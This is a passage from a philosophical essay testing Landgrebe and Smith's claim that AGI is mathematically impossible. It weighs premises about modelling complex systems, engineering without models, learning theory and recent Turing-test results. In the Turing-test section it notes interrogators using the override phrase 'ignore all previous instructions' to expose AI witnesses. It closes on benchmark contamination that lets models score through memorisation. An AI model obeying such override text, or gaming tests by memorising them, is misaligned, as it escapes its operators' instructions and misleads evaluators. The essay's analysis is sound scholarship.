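Rapaport also asks what turbulence has to do with thinking. Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that the brain's blood vessels are full of turbulence, that the spread of electric currents in the brain has some of its characteristics, and that nobody has even the beginnings of a mathematical model of these things. The claim about blood looks wrong. In the large arteries at the base of a healthy brain, the Reynolds number is typically a few hundred, and in the capillaries, where blood delivers its oxygen, it is far below 1. Turbulence does occur where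 disease has narrowed an artery, but nobody thinks it makes people more intelligent. The claim about electric currents is more plausible, since the neuroscientists Gustavo Deco and Morten Kringelbach reported turbulence-like patterns in human brain activity in 2020. But they did so using Kolmogorov's theory and a mathematical model of the whole brain as a set of linked oscillators, which is crude but is at least the beginning of a model.

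The many-body problem is to work out how several objects move under each other's gravity. Landgrebe and Smith use it to illustrate mathematical impossibility because it has no general analytical solution, meaning roughly a formula that gives the objects' positions at any time. However, in 1912 the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman found an infinite sum that gives the motion of three bodies at all times, from nearly any starting point. It is useless in practice, because ordinary astronomical accuracy would require an estimated 10^8,000,000 terms. But astronomers compute planetary orbits without a general formula, by calculating the planets' motion in small time steps, so the lack of a formula doesn't establish B2.

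Simon also accepts that exact solutions are out of reach for most complex systems, and that chaos and changing statistics make good approximations harder to find. But he objects that B2 requires suitable approximations to be unavailable in principle, however much computing power people have, and he thinks Landgrebe and Smith have only shown that such approximations often take a great deal of computing power. Besides the spacecraft that NASA steered into an asteroid, he points to NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission, which brought a sample from another asteroid back to Earth.

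These are favourable cases. An asteroid's orbit stays predictable for much longer than a space mission lasts, and the asteroid's make-up doesn't change during the mission. Brains may be far worse on both counts, but someone would have to estimate how much worse, and Landgrebe and Smith offer no estimate.

In another passage that Rapaport quotes, Landgrebe and Smith argue that any approximate model of a complex system is "predestined to fail", because its results will deviate exponentially from reality. Rapaport takes this as their closest approach to a logical proof, and reads it as a claim about the amount of computing required. But it is more naturally read as a claim about chaos, which makes even a perfect model deviate if it starts from a very slightly wrong state. If brains are chaotic, two brains that were almost identical this morning will be doing different things by the afternoon,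 and both will still be intelligent. Exponential deviation therefore prevents a model from tracking one particular brain, but it doesn't show that the model would fail at everything brains do.

### Perpetual motion and the authority of physicists

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI with a perpetual motion machine. The comparison is attractive because nobody needs to examine each new design for such a machine. Energy is conserved, so no machine can put out more than it takes in. If some law forbade adequate models of complex systems, nobody would need to examine each new AI method either.

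Landgrebe and Smith's comparison of AGI to a perpetual motion machine needs a scientific law that rules out AGI. Rapaport notes that the AI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel used the same comparison in 2007 to make the opposite point, that well-established laws count against perpetual motion but no known science counts against AGI. Landgrebe and Smith answered in 2024 by pointing to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They call it a major insight of physics that non-ergodic, driven systems with changing state spaces (roughly, changing sets of possible states) elude mathematical modelling. But the laws of thermodynamics limit what can be done with energy, not how well a model can predict. Physicists have certainly found such systems very hard to model, but that difficulty does not establish a law against modelling them, whereas conservation of energy rests on more than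 failed attempts to build perpetual motion machines.

Another difference is that nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine, whereas general intelligence already exists in billions of brains made of ordinary matter. Landgrebe and Smith accept this. No law of physics can rule out an intelligent physical system, so any barrier must be a limit on what people can find out or build.

Landgrebe and Smith also write that anyone who supposes a suitable mathematics will come must suppose that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg were wrong to conclude that it never will. Heisenberg's best-known remark on the subject is a joke. As Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) retells it, he reputedly planned to ask God why there was relativity and why there was turbulence, and expected an answer only about relativity. People tell much the same story about the British mathematician Horace Lamb.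 Even if Heisenberg did say it, the joke expresses despair at a hard problem and doesn't show whether the problem can be solved. Feynman, however, complains in the chapter on flowing water in his *Lectures on Physics* that nobody can yet see what the equations contain, but adds that a future age may well find a method for doing so.

### No known method and no possible method

Rapaport divides B2 into two claims. The Epistemic Cannot, as he calls it, is that no currently known mathematical method can model complex systems. The Logical Cannot is that no such method is possible. The book's conclusion depends on the Logical Cannot, but he argues that Landgrebe and Smith support only the Epistemic one. As evidence, he quotes phrases of theirs such as "any known type of mathematical model" and "any existing form of mathematics". He also notes that they offer nothing like Turing's halting proof.

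A survey of methods could establish the Logical Cannot if the list were complete. Rapaport gives a small reason to doubt that it is. Landgrebe and Smith say at one point that a computer can carry out three types of logic, and he adds three more, one of which researchers at his and Smith's university had worked on for some forty years. Landgrebe and Smith could respond that they need no list, because every AI program, present or future, must compute something that a Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer, which can run any program) can compute. That would cover every method, but they would then have to show that nothing a Turing machine can compute would be an adequate model of a brain, and a survey of the methods tried so far does not show that.

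The computer scientist Walid Saba came to a similar view, though he was more sympathetic to the argument. In a December 2022 review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, he called it perhaps the strongest argument anyone had made against AGI, and found it very convincing that complex systems lie beyond all known mathematics. But he cautioned that "never" is a very long time, and that mental processes might follow mathematics nobody has discovered yet. He added that people can build things they cannot model, such as programs that rewrite themselves as they run. The last point is an objection to the claim that a model is needed, but not to B2.

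Saba's appeal to undiscovered mathematics would be weak if B2 had been proven. No future discovery will produce a general halting checker, for example, because one has been proven impossible. B2 has no such proof, so Saba only needs it to be possible that a modelling method exists. But that possibility doesn't make its discovery likely.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the new mathematics would have to outdo the calculus, but this does not supply the missing proof. According to Rapaport, they write that mathematicians will of course discover new types of models, and then that leaders in the field have ruled out the revolution required. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus either. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says of such a revolution, "We are not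 holding our breath." This is a sensible attitude to an unlikely event, but it does not show that the event is impossible.

### The replies of 2024 and 2026

In their 2024 reply to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith denied that they require a perfect model. They argued that we lack the mathematical ability to model any complex system, even a parrot that immediately copes with a new situation while looking for food. Mathematics, they said, describes regularities and cannot capture irregular behaviour. They traced this limit to the foundations of our mathematical skills, which they thought were almost certainly biological.

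This changes the argument a good deal. In the book, Landgrebe and Smith had explicitly said that mathematical impossibility does not come from a shortcoming of "human brains". A limit in human biology would apply only to humans, unlike Turing's theorem, which would apply even to a mathematician of unlimited talent. Establishing such a biological limit would require evidence about what humans can learn and invent.

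Such a limit could still be permanent, since people may be as incapable of learning the mathematics of brains as crows are of learning calculus. But people use computers to fit models with billions of adjustable numbers that nobody could have written down, so they may be able to find mathematics that they could not devise unaided. In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that they do not think humans can produce the necessary mathematics with optimisation algorithms either. They give reasons for doubting that training on past data can do it, but they do not prove that every such search must fail.

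The 2026 reply also takes up a physicist's argument against them. If the brain is a physical system, and a sufficiently powerful computer can simulate any physical system, then a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith dispute the second assumption, which they rightly call a conjecture. But they also say that its truth would not hurt their case, because in-principle simulability is compatible with "the in-practice unobtainability of relevant models". A simulation needs the right equations and the starting state of the brain's about 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with an environment that constantly acts on them. They claim that nobody can obtain the models, the parameters and the starting conditions, not that a complex system's behaviour is "uncomputable once known".

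In the same paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe their conclusion as "modal and universal", by which they mean that no machine will ever achieve AGI. "Universal" means that the conclusion covers all machines at all times, and "modal" means that it concerns what can happen as well as what will. It is unclear whether unobtainability in practice can support such a claim.

A practical limit can sometimes justify saying that something will never be done. For example, no computer will ever play through every possible game of chess. The number of games is finite and each is easy to play, but there are something like 10¹²⁰ of them, and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The claim is justified by a lower bound, which is a proof that any method needs at least a certain number of steps, in this case one per game.

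Landgrebe and Smith do not establish a lower bound on the computation needed to model a brain adequately. Their figure of 10²⁶ particles applies to an exact, particle-by-particle simulation, which is about the most demanding method anyone could choose. We cannot infer from it how simple an adequate model could be, just as we cannot infer from the number of molecules in the air how many measurements a five-day forecast needs. Quantum physics does prevent an exact copy of a particular brain, because nobody can measure the complete unknown state of a single object without disturbing it. But intelligence does not depend on the exact state of every particle in the brain, since that state changes constantly while the person remains just as intelligent.

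They also allow for partial models. In 2023 they wrote that machines can at best create partial emulations of a complex system like the human mind. In 2026 they count large language models among the partial models and credit them with mostly correct syntax (grammatical structure). The Astral Codex Ten reviewer thought in 2023 that the models had already mastered syntax and were making headway with meaning. Whoever is right about meaning, Landgrebe and Smith can defend B2 only by showing that there is a limit partial models cannot pass and explaining why it falls short of general intelligence. If partial models can keep improving without such a limit, they may eventually become adequate for the task, which is all that Landgrebe and Smith say they require.

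In their closing discussion, Landgrebe and Smith grant that the opposing theoretical results establish "in-principle computational adequacy", but conclude a few lines later that complex systems are "out of scope for mathematics". These claims conflict, because if a computer could in principle reproduce a system's behaviour, that behaviour is within the scope of mathematics, even if nobody ever works out how to do it. Their 2026 wording makes B2 easier to defend, but it no longer supports the conclusion that AGI is mathematically impossible, and at most supports a forecast that nobody will find the models.

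There is some evidence for that forecast. Landgrebe and Smith point out that the standard textbook of neuroscience runs to 1,696 pages and contains almost no mathematics. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer mentions the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have mapped all the connections between them, but as of 2023 nobody could model the worm's behaviour. Computing power can hardly be the obstacle with so few neurons, so Landgrebe and Smith are right that faster machines alone will not solve the problem. But part of the trouble is missing data, since a map of the connections does not show how strong each one is or whether it excites or inhibits. Neuroscience also has some successful models. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote down equations for the nerve impulse in a squid and calculated from them that it should travel at 18.8 metres per second, close to the measured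 speed of 21.2.

Unlike a theorem, a forecast can also become more or less secure as evidence comes in. Landgrebe and Smith's forecast about brains should look less secure if someone builds a model that predicts most of what a roundworm does, and more secure if another thirty years of work on the worm fail.

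## Whether building intelligence requires a model of the brain

Even if the forecast is right and nobody ever finds a mathematical model that predicts what a human brain does, AGI is out of reach only if building one requires such a model. Landgrebe and Smith argue that it does. Their premise A2 is that the only way to engineer an AGI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, and B1 is that emulating a system's behaviour requires a mathematical model that predicts it.

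Landgrebe explained his thinking in a 2022 Digital Trends interview, *Why A.I. will never rule the world*. He said that if people perfectly understood how each molecule of the brain works, they could probably replicate it by putting everything into equations and running them on a computer. But he pointed out that nobody understands even the most primitive bacterial cell that well. In this view, engineers first describe how a mind works and then build one from the description.

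### How much a copy has to reproduce

"Emulate" can mean several things. Rapaport treats simulation (the same outputs by any method) and full emulation (the same outputs by the same method) as the ends of a spectrum, and most copies fall in between.

Arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, shows how far apart the two ends can be. A person adds two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is too large. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small neural network that had learned such sums from examples. The network turned each number into angles, combined them by means of the identity

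cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

and found the answer from the combined angle. It gives the answers a person would give but reaches them by a completely different route, so it simulates the person's arithmetic without emulating it.

Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith's book, which defines emulation as the imitation of one entity's behaviour by another, with the aim "to mimic behaviour". He places this near the full-emulation end, but the definition fits simulation at least as well. If mimicking behaviour is enough, A2 is easy to accept, since an AGI must by definition do what people can do. But then A2 lets engineers use any mechanism that works, whether or not the brain uses it. If emulation means reproducing the brain's inner workings, A2 is a strong claim that needs its own argument.

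Landgrebe and Smith's argument that building intelligence requires a model of the brain relies largely on language. They hold that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and that an AI on its way to a Singularity would have to talk people into helping it. This is a good reason to think that an AGI needs some typically human abilities, but it would be a reason to copy the human brain only if no other mechanism could produce them. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer observes that the brain does much more than produce intelligence, and that nobody knows how many of its processes a machine would need. Rapaport adds that there is no generic brain to copy. Human intelligence covers a range, as his colleague Stuart C. Shapiro told him, and an AGI only has to get within that range.

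Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unlike any human's. If they are right, machines can be intelligent without emulating people, which counts against A2. But it doesn't follow that AGI is coming, because a system that falls far below human level in some domains fails the usual definition of AGI, however capable it is in others. Someone would still have to close those gaps.

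### One particular hurricane, or another hurricane

Simon's objection applies even if emulation requires a close likeness. It builds on his distinction between predicting a particular hurricane and generating storms that behave like hurricanes. Philosophers call hurricanes in general a type and each individual hurricane a token. Simon argues that if complex systems cannot be adequately modelled, that would at most rule out copying a particular brain. People could still make a new token of the same type, and an AGI is a new token. He adds that the relevant type is "system that has human-level intelligence", which may be much easier to produce than a system as complex as a human being.

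Landgrebe and Smith do sometimes require a copy of the token, meaning a particular person. Rapaport quotes them as writing that explaining how mind and body are related would depend on understanding individual human beings rather than general types. This matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to live on as a computer program, because a program that only resembles people in general would not preserve that person. Simon thinks the question is open even in this case, since a person can change a good deal over the years and remain the same person.

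Simon admits that the distinction doesn't prove that anyone can build the type. Perhaps people handle storms, markets and each other so well that only a machine with adequate models of those things could match them. Landgrebe and Smith suggest something like this in their 2021 paper, where they argue that an artificial agent would have to cope with surroundings full of complex systems, which nobody can model by hand or by training. Simon replies with a dilemma. If coping means doing as well as someone with adequate models of hurricanes, people don't cope with hurricanes. If it means getting by with rough and often mistaken approximations, people do cope, but a machine could use such approximations too.

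### Making things without modelling them

Evolution produced human intelligence without a model. Landgrebe and Smith agree, and in 2024 they granted that people can create intelligence without mathematics, for instance by having children. B1 must therefore be a claim about what engineers can do, not about how intelligence arises in general.

Breeders also change brains they don't understand. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, keeping only the tamest in each generation. According to his colleague Lyudmila Trut, 18% of the pups actively sought human company by the tenth generation, and 35% did by the twentieth. Belyaev had no model of a fox's brain and needed only to tell which foxes were tamest. But he started with animals that already had brains, so breeding shows that people can steer a brain's behaviour without a model of it, not that they can build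 a brain.

Aircraft are the usual example of building from scratch. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly. The history is a little less simple. In late 1901 Orville and Wilbur Wright tested up to 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, because their gliders had lifted less than the published figures promised. They used a formula for lift,

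L = k V² S C

where V is the speed of the air, S the area of the wing, C a number measured for each shape and k a constant for air. They also found that the accepted value of k was about 50% too high. So the Wrights did have a mathematical model, and a predictive one, but it was a model of their wings and not of a bird. Their success counts against the aeronautical version of A2, that the only way to fly is to emulate birds. It leaves open whether engineers need a predictive model of the thing they are building.

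In 1996 Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, built a working circuit before he could explain how it worked. He used a computer to evolve circuits for a reprogrammable chip. The program began with random layouts, loaded each onto the real chip, and scored it by how well it told a high tone from a low one. It then copied the best layouts with small random changes, repeating this for thousands of generations. The final circuit used fewer than 40 of the 100 cells available. Some of those cells had no wired connection to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them. The circuit was also unreliable. It worked worse on a different part of the chip, apparently because it relied on physical quirks of the cells where it had evolved.

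Engineers now make neural networks by a similar but much more efficient method. They start with random numbers, measure the network's error on a batch of examples, and change every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

θ ← θ − η∇E(θ)

Here θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, E for the error, η for the size of the step and ∇E for the direction in which the error rises fastest. The engineers choose the examples, the general layout and the measure of error, but not the method the trained network will use to solve its task, which they generally can't predict. The clock-arithmetic network, for example, uses angles, though its makers didn't program it to.

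In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith answered the objection that engineers often work by trial and error. They wrote that if a device does what it is meant to do, "there is (or can be built) in every case a mathematical model" of how it works. They thought this was even clearer for neural networks, because each one is an algorithm.

The words in brackets are a large concession. According to B1, engineers need the model to build the system, but if somebody can construct the model later, not having it now doesn't prevent them from building the system. For example, Nanda and colleagues worked out the mathematics of the clock network after it had learned to add.

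The point about algorithms causes a worse problem for the argument. If a network's algorithm counts as the model that B1 requires, training the network automatically produces that model. But it is a model of the network, and the premise granted here, that complex systems cannot be modelled, concerns the brain. To rule out AGI, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that no algorithm could have general intelligence. They cannot use that as a premise, because it is the conclusion they set out to prove.

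Having the algorithm also doesn't let us predict what it will do. We can find out how a network responds to one input by running it, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. In his review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, Walid Saba recalls a remark by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that we can build systems we cannot understand. Saba's self-rewriting programs are an example. Ordinary computers run them without difficulty, but by Turing's halting theorem no general method can work out in advance what they will do.

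Landgrebe and Smith could reply that engineering means meeting requirements, and that nobody can promise to meet a requirement without a prediction. That is sometimes true, as with bridges, which nobody would build by trial and error. But engineers can also build first and test afterwards. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith accepted that the tests for a machine need not be mathematical, and claimed that there is no mathematical model of how tyres slow a car or an aircraft by friction. Car makers do have formulas for this, but the best known is a curve fitted to measurements of real tyres. Testing only covers the cases somebody tried, which is a good reason to distrust a machine that nobody can predict, but not a reason to think that nobody can build one.

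The computer scientist Peter Denning defends a premise close to B1. As SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence* reports, he argues that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words or symbols, and that it therefore cannot get into a machine. A virtuoso violinist, for example, cannot tell a pupil how to play beautifully. Denning also cites Cyc, a project that spent 40 years writing down common-sense facts, reached 25 million entries, and still fell short of the common sense an expert needs. Cyc is strong evidence that people cannot write common sense down. But the violinist's pupils do learn to play without a description, through practice and correction, and training a network is much more like this than like Cyc. Denning holds that machine learning cannot capture tacit knowledge either, but neither example establishes that.

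### Chalmers's two routes to AI

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers gave separate arguments for AI by emulation and AI by evolution. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that the emulation will be an AI. By "machine" he meant a system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is any kind of machine, but their disagreement with Chalmers is partly about the word, because they too think that everything in the brain obeys physical law.

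The main disagreement is over whether people will be able to emulate the brain. Chalmers asked only for a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A team could try to build this from the bottom up by modelling each kind of neuron, mapping the connections and running the program, without having equations for the brain as a whole. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the functional parts of an organism are also complex systems, so the modelling fails at the first step. Anyone who accepts their premise that no complex system can be modelled adequately has to reject this approach. Chalmers's first argument therefore depends on whether that premise, which this section assumes, is true.

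Chalmers's second argument doesn't depend on a model of the brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so he reasoned that people should be able to produce it too, and much faster. One way would be to vary programs and select the best, as Thompson did with circuits.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that this argument wrongly treats evolution and human activity as equivalent. Intelligence arose through an immense series of events, nearly all of them chance, and from a drive to survive and reproduce that nobody knows how to engineer. They say that nobody can imitate evolutionary pressure either, except in highly artificial conditions such as a Petri dish. They add that if we knew how to emulate evolution, we would not need to, because intelligent life is less complex than the process that produced it and so would be easier to emulate.

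The last point assumes that using a process requires a model of it. Belyaev used selection without modelling the evolution of foxes. Programs don't need a drive to reproduce either, because the computer copies the ones with the best scores. But the objection about chance is serious. Chalmers himself mentioned that evolution might have needed enormous luck or a history nobody could duplicate. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made the worry more precise in 2012. Anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve must live on a planet where it did, so its evolution here tells us very little about the odds. It might have taken a series of accidents that happens on one planet in a trillion.

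Some evidence suggests that the odds were better than that, at least for the earlier steps. Crows and apes both solve new problems with tools, although their last common ancestor, which lived more than 300 million years ago, probably could not. Octopuses, whose line split off even earlier, can open jars. Human language, however, evolved only once as far as anyone knows. Chalmers's argument therefore makes it plausible that some blind search can find intelligence, but how long the search would take remains quite uncertain.

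### Whether a program can be a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith could instead make the weaker claim that building intelligence may not require a model of the brain, but that only a complex system can be intelligent and computers run only logic systems. Simon considers this position and doubts that computers run only logic systems.

The Game of Life, his simplest example, has two rules. A cell that is off switches on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on. A cell that is on stays on if two or three neighbours are on, and otherwise switches off. These rules produce patterns that move, collide and build other patterns. The smallest moving pattern, the glider, has five cells and shifts one square diagonally every four steps. Players have built working computers out of Life patterns, so by Turing's theorem no general method can tell whether a given starting pattern will ever die out.

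Landgrebe and Smith answered in 2024 that such programs mimic some of the output of complex systems without being complex themselves. They hold that a machine's set of possible states stays fixed, whereas a complex system acquires new kinds of elements and new ways to behave. This is true of Life at the level of cells, which are always on or off, but it looks false at the level of patterns, because gliders can appear where there were none. In their 2021 paper, they write that delimiting a system means selecting a level of granularity, and they give a child learning to walk as an example of a complex system acquiring new variables. A physicist who described the child atom by atom would need no new variable for walking. If Landgrebe and Smith may describe the child at a level where new variables appear, Simon may describe Life at the level of its patterns.

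A network in training is a more relevant case, because people use such networks to build AI. Simon notes that training can be chaotic, or nearly so, when the network is close to the border between two solutions. Even after training, different layers do different jobs, and the attention mechanism lets the network treat the same word differently in different contexts. He also mentions neural organoids, small clusters of living brain cells that people can program. Even if no computer qualifies, these surely do, although they are not software.

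Simon's examples weaken the claim that machines lack the complexity that intelligence needs, but they don't show that complexity produces intelligence. The Game of Life is more useful as a counterexample to the idea behind B1. John Conway invented it in 1970 and knew all its rules, but he couldn't predict what they would produce. He offered $50 to anyone who could prove or disprove that some starting pattern grows without limit, and a team at MIT won by finding one that does.

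### Responding to new situations

In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that a parrot looking for food can master a novel situation "without any trial-and-error attempts or prior experience", but that the Go-playing program AlphaGo cannot find novel solutions to problems it has not encountered. The parrot example is also relevant to B1, though less directly than it may seem.

The remark about the parrot implies that its brain needs no model of a situation before meeting it. This is consistent with B1, the claim that engineers need a model of the brain, but it fits badly with the 2021 argument that an agent surrounded by complex systems fails because nobody can model its surroundings in advance. If brains manage without such a model, success in a new situation doesn't in general require one. Landgrebe and Smith would then have to explain why a computer needs one. They could answer that a computer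 is a logic system, but that would return us to the dispute over the Game of Life.

The remark also suggests that the predictive model in B1 is the wrong requirement. If a brain has no stored answer for each situation, an engineer who wants to match it needs a mechanism that can produce good answers as situations arise, not a forecast of the brain's answers. Chess programs already work this way in a very small domain. A strong program constantly meets positions no one has seen before, and its programmers cannot predict its moves, because if they could, they could play as well as it does. Landgrebe and Smith would rightly object that the rules of chess never change, while the situations they have in mind can break any rule the programmer thought of.

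People can also be prepared for a situation they have never experienced. Someone who is locked out and gets in with a bent coat hanger may never have done it before, but they have handled wires, doors and hooks since childhood, with hands and a brain that evolved for manipulating objects. A machine trained on many other problems would be similarly prepared for a new one, provided that what it learned from them carries over.

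## Whether systems trained on past data can handle new situations

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that what a machine learns from old problems carries over to really new ones. In 2026 they gave a mathematical reason from statistical learning theory, the study of when a system trained on examples will also do well on examples it has never seen. They also predicted what AI systems will be unable to do, so readers can check their view against results.

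### Empirical risk and true risk

Suppose a system f gives an answer f(x) to each input x, and the right answer is y. A loss function ℓ measures how bad a mistake is. In the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The empirical risk is the average loss over n examples that somebody has collected:

R̂(f) = (1/n) [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The true risk is the expected loss over everything the system might meet:

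R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

The true risk is the average loss over all pairs (x, y), weighted by their probability under some distribution D. Training lowers the empirical risk, but users care about the true risk, which nobody can calculate directly because it includes cases that nobody has collected.

The empirical risk can still be a very good guide. Suppose engineers try out a finished system on n fresh examples that come independently from D. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

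|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right side is about 0.014. If the system gets 3% of the examples wrong, engineers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is between 1.6% and 4.4%. They can conclude this without knowing how the system works, as long as the test examples and the situations in later use come from the same distribution.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition always fails in human life. They claim that D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀, where D₀ is the distribution of the training data and D₁ is the distribution of the situations the system meets later. The formula treats the distributions loosely as sets and means that the later situations always include something the training data lacked. They argue that this happens because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so no stretch of their history shows everything they might do.

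A difference between D₀ and D₁ is a distribution shift, and such shifts cause failures in practice. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. The networks did noticeably worse on X-rays from a third. They could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, and because one hospital had far more pneumonia patients than the other, this helped them predict pneumonia in the training data but not elsewhere.

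### What a shift takes away

Suppose that a fraction q of the situations in use are of kinds absent from the training data, and that the rest come from the old distribution. Then

R₁ = (1 − q) R₀ + q R_new

where R₀ is the error rate on familiar situations, R_new the error rate on new ones and R₁ the overall rate. If R₀ is 1% and q is 10%, R₁ is 0.9% for a system that gets every new case right and 10.9% for one that gets every new case wrong. The shift has removed the guarantee, but it has not determined R_new, which depends on what the system learned.

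The network that learned clock arithmetic is a simple example. A clock with 113 hours has 113², or 12,769, possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, and it got nearly all the others right because it had learned to add angles, which works for every sum. A system that only stored the 3,831 training sums would also have zero empirical risk, but it would have to guess the remaining 8,938. Nanda's team picked the training sums at random, which is an easier test than a real shift, but a system that has learned a correct method will be right whichever sums its makers leave out.

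Non-ergodicity is also different from distribution shift. Wealth in Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet we can predict very well how the next million players will fare from the records of a million past players. A program that has seen only summer weather faces a distribution shift in winter, even if the seasons are perfectly regular. How well a system handles new situations depends on how much of the range of possible cases its data cover. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is therefore stronger for world history, which has happened only once, than for conversation, where we have records from many millions of people.

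These formulas apply to any learner, whatever it is made of. People also have no guarantee of success in situations unlike any they have experienced, so if the lack of a guarantee made intelligence impossible, people could not be intelligent. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this is what they mean by intelligence. People sometimes manage this, but often they adapt by trial and error. In the 1890s the psychologist George Stratton wore lenses that turned his view upside down. At first he reached in the wrong direction for things he could plainly see, but after about a week he moved around fairly easily.

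Landgrebe and Smith can treat people and machines differently only if they also assume that brains can cope with new situations in some way that no program could. They base this assumption on their book's argument about complex systems, and learning theory does not add to that argument.

One practical difference, however, is that Stratton's brain kept changing while he wore the lenses, whereas the adjustable numbers in a language model normally stay fixed after training. The model can still use earlier parts of the conversation, including its own notes, so its behaviour can change. Only experiments can show how far this helps it handle new situations.

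### The universal approximation theorem

Some people answer Landgrebe and Smith with a theorem about what neural networks can represent. George Cybenko proved a version of it in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved another the same year. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region K, and any tolerance ε greater than zero. Then there is a network of the form

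g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K. Here A, b and C hold the network's adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed curve, which can be any continuous curve that is not a polynomial. A common choice is σ(z) = max(0, z), which is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line. Each unit of the network then contributes a line with one bend in it, and enough bent lines added together can follow any continuous curve as closely as anyone likes.

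If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, the universal approximation theorem seems to imply that some neural network could produce it. Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem shows only that such a network exists. It does not guarantee that training on a finite amount of data will find the right weights, and the search can be very hard.

They also object that the theorem applies only to a bounded region, while new situations keep arising outside any region fixed in advance. For example, a network of bent lines can fit sin x almost perfectly from x = 0 to x = 100, but beyond its last bend its output continues in a straight line while the sine keeps rising and falling. Adding units can extend the fit, but no finite network of this kind fits the sine for all x.

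Landgrebe and Smith's remaining objection is that the theorem needs a fixed function to approximate, and a complex system may not provide one. This seems weaker, at least for language. People do give different replies to the same words, but a language model computes probabilities for what comes next, given everything said so far, so the function it approximates can include that variation. Language also changes over the years, which means a model needs retraining, but this doesn't show that it could never work. Landgrebe and Smith rightly conclude that representational capacity is not the bottleneck, and that the theorem does not show that anyone can learn the right function.

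### Fifteen minutes of conversation

Landgrebe and Smith argue in one chapter of their book that machines will not master human language. In 2024 they added that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the universe, so nobody could ever collect the training material.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) gave models the test that Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with two "witnesses" at once, one human and one AI, and then decides which is human. The interrogators and human witnesses were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. They played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. If interrogators could not tell the difference, they would pick the AI as the human about half the time.

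Jones and Bergen gave some models only brief instructions and background information. They also told others to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. They included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. They later repeated the test with 205 new participants and a fixed time of 15 minutes. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

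| AI witness | Picked as human, 5-minute games | Picked as human, 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human significantly more often than they picked the real people it competed against. In the longer games, the typical conversation had 22 messages. By Landgrebe and Smith's own count, the models can have seen only a tiny fraction of such conversations in training, yet they handled new ones, much as children learn to add without seeing every pair of numbers.

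The test has limits as a measure of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a trick like telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest this may have pushed the models outside the usual range of conversation, where Landgrebe and Smith would expect them to fail. However, the interrogators who did it may simply have been better at the game. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models may be less good at working out for themselves what would make them seem human.

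Landgrebe and Smith do not discuss this result in their 2026 paper. In 2024 they said that chatbots react to what people type but cannot maintain a conversation that meets psychologically demanding needs. Fifteen minutes with a stranger hardly tests that. Their prediction has failed if mastering conversation includes ordinary small talk, but if it means something like being a good friend or therapist over several years, nobody has tested it in this way. Jones and Bergen propose games lasting an hour or more, with expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers.

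### When the answers are in the training data

Most evidence about AI abilities comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Landgrebe and Smith argue that many of these scores are unreliable, partly because test questions or their answers get into the training data. This is called contamination, and it can let a model score well through memorization.

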